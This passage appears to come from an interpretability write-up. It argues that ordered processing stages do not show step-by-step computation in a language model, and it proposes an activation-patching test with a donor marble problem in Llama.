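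Stages that occur in order also don't show that a model computes the answer step by step. It could plan (a + b) × c − d, insert the numbers and reach 9 without ever working out that Cal has 14. Qu and Gomes did not probe for intermediate quantities, although Brauer and colleagues found such values inside DeepSeek-V3 when it answered directly. The donor problem, in which Cal has 27 marbles, could test this in Llama. If copying its activations from the computation layers changed the answer from 9 to 22, the model would be using Cal's number to find Dee's.
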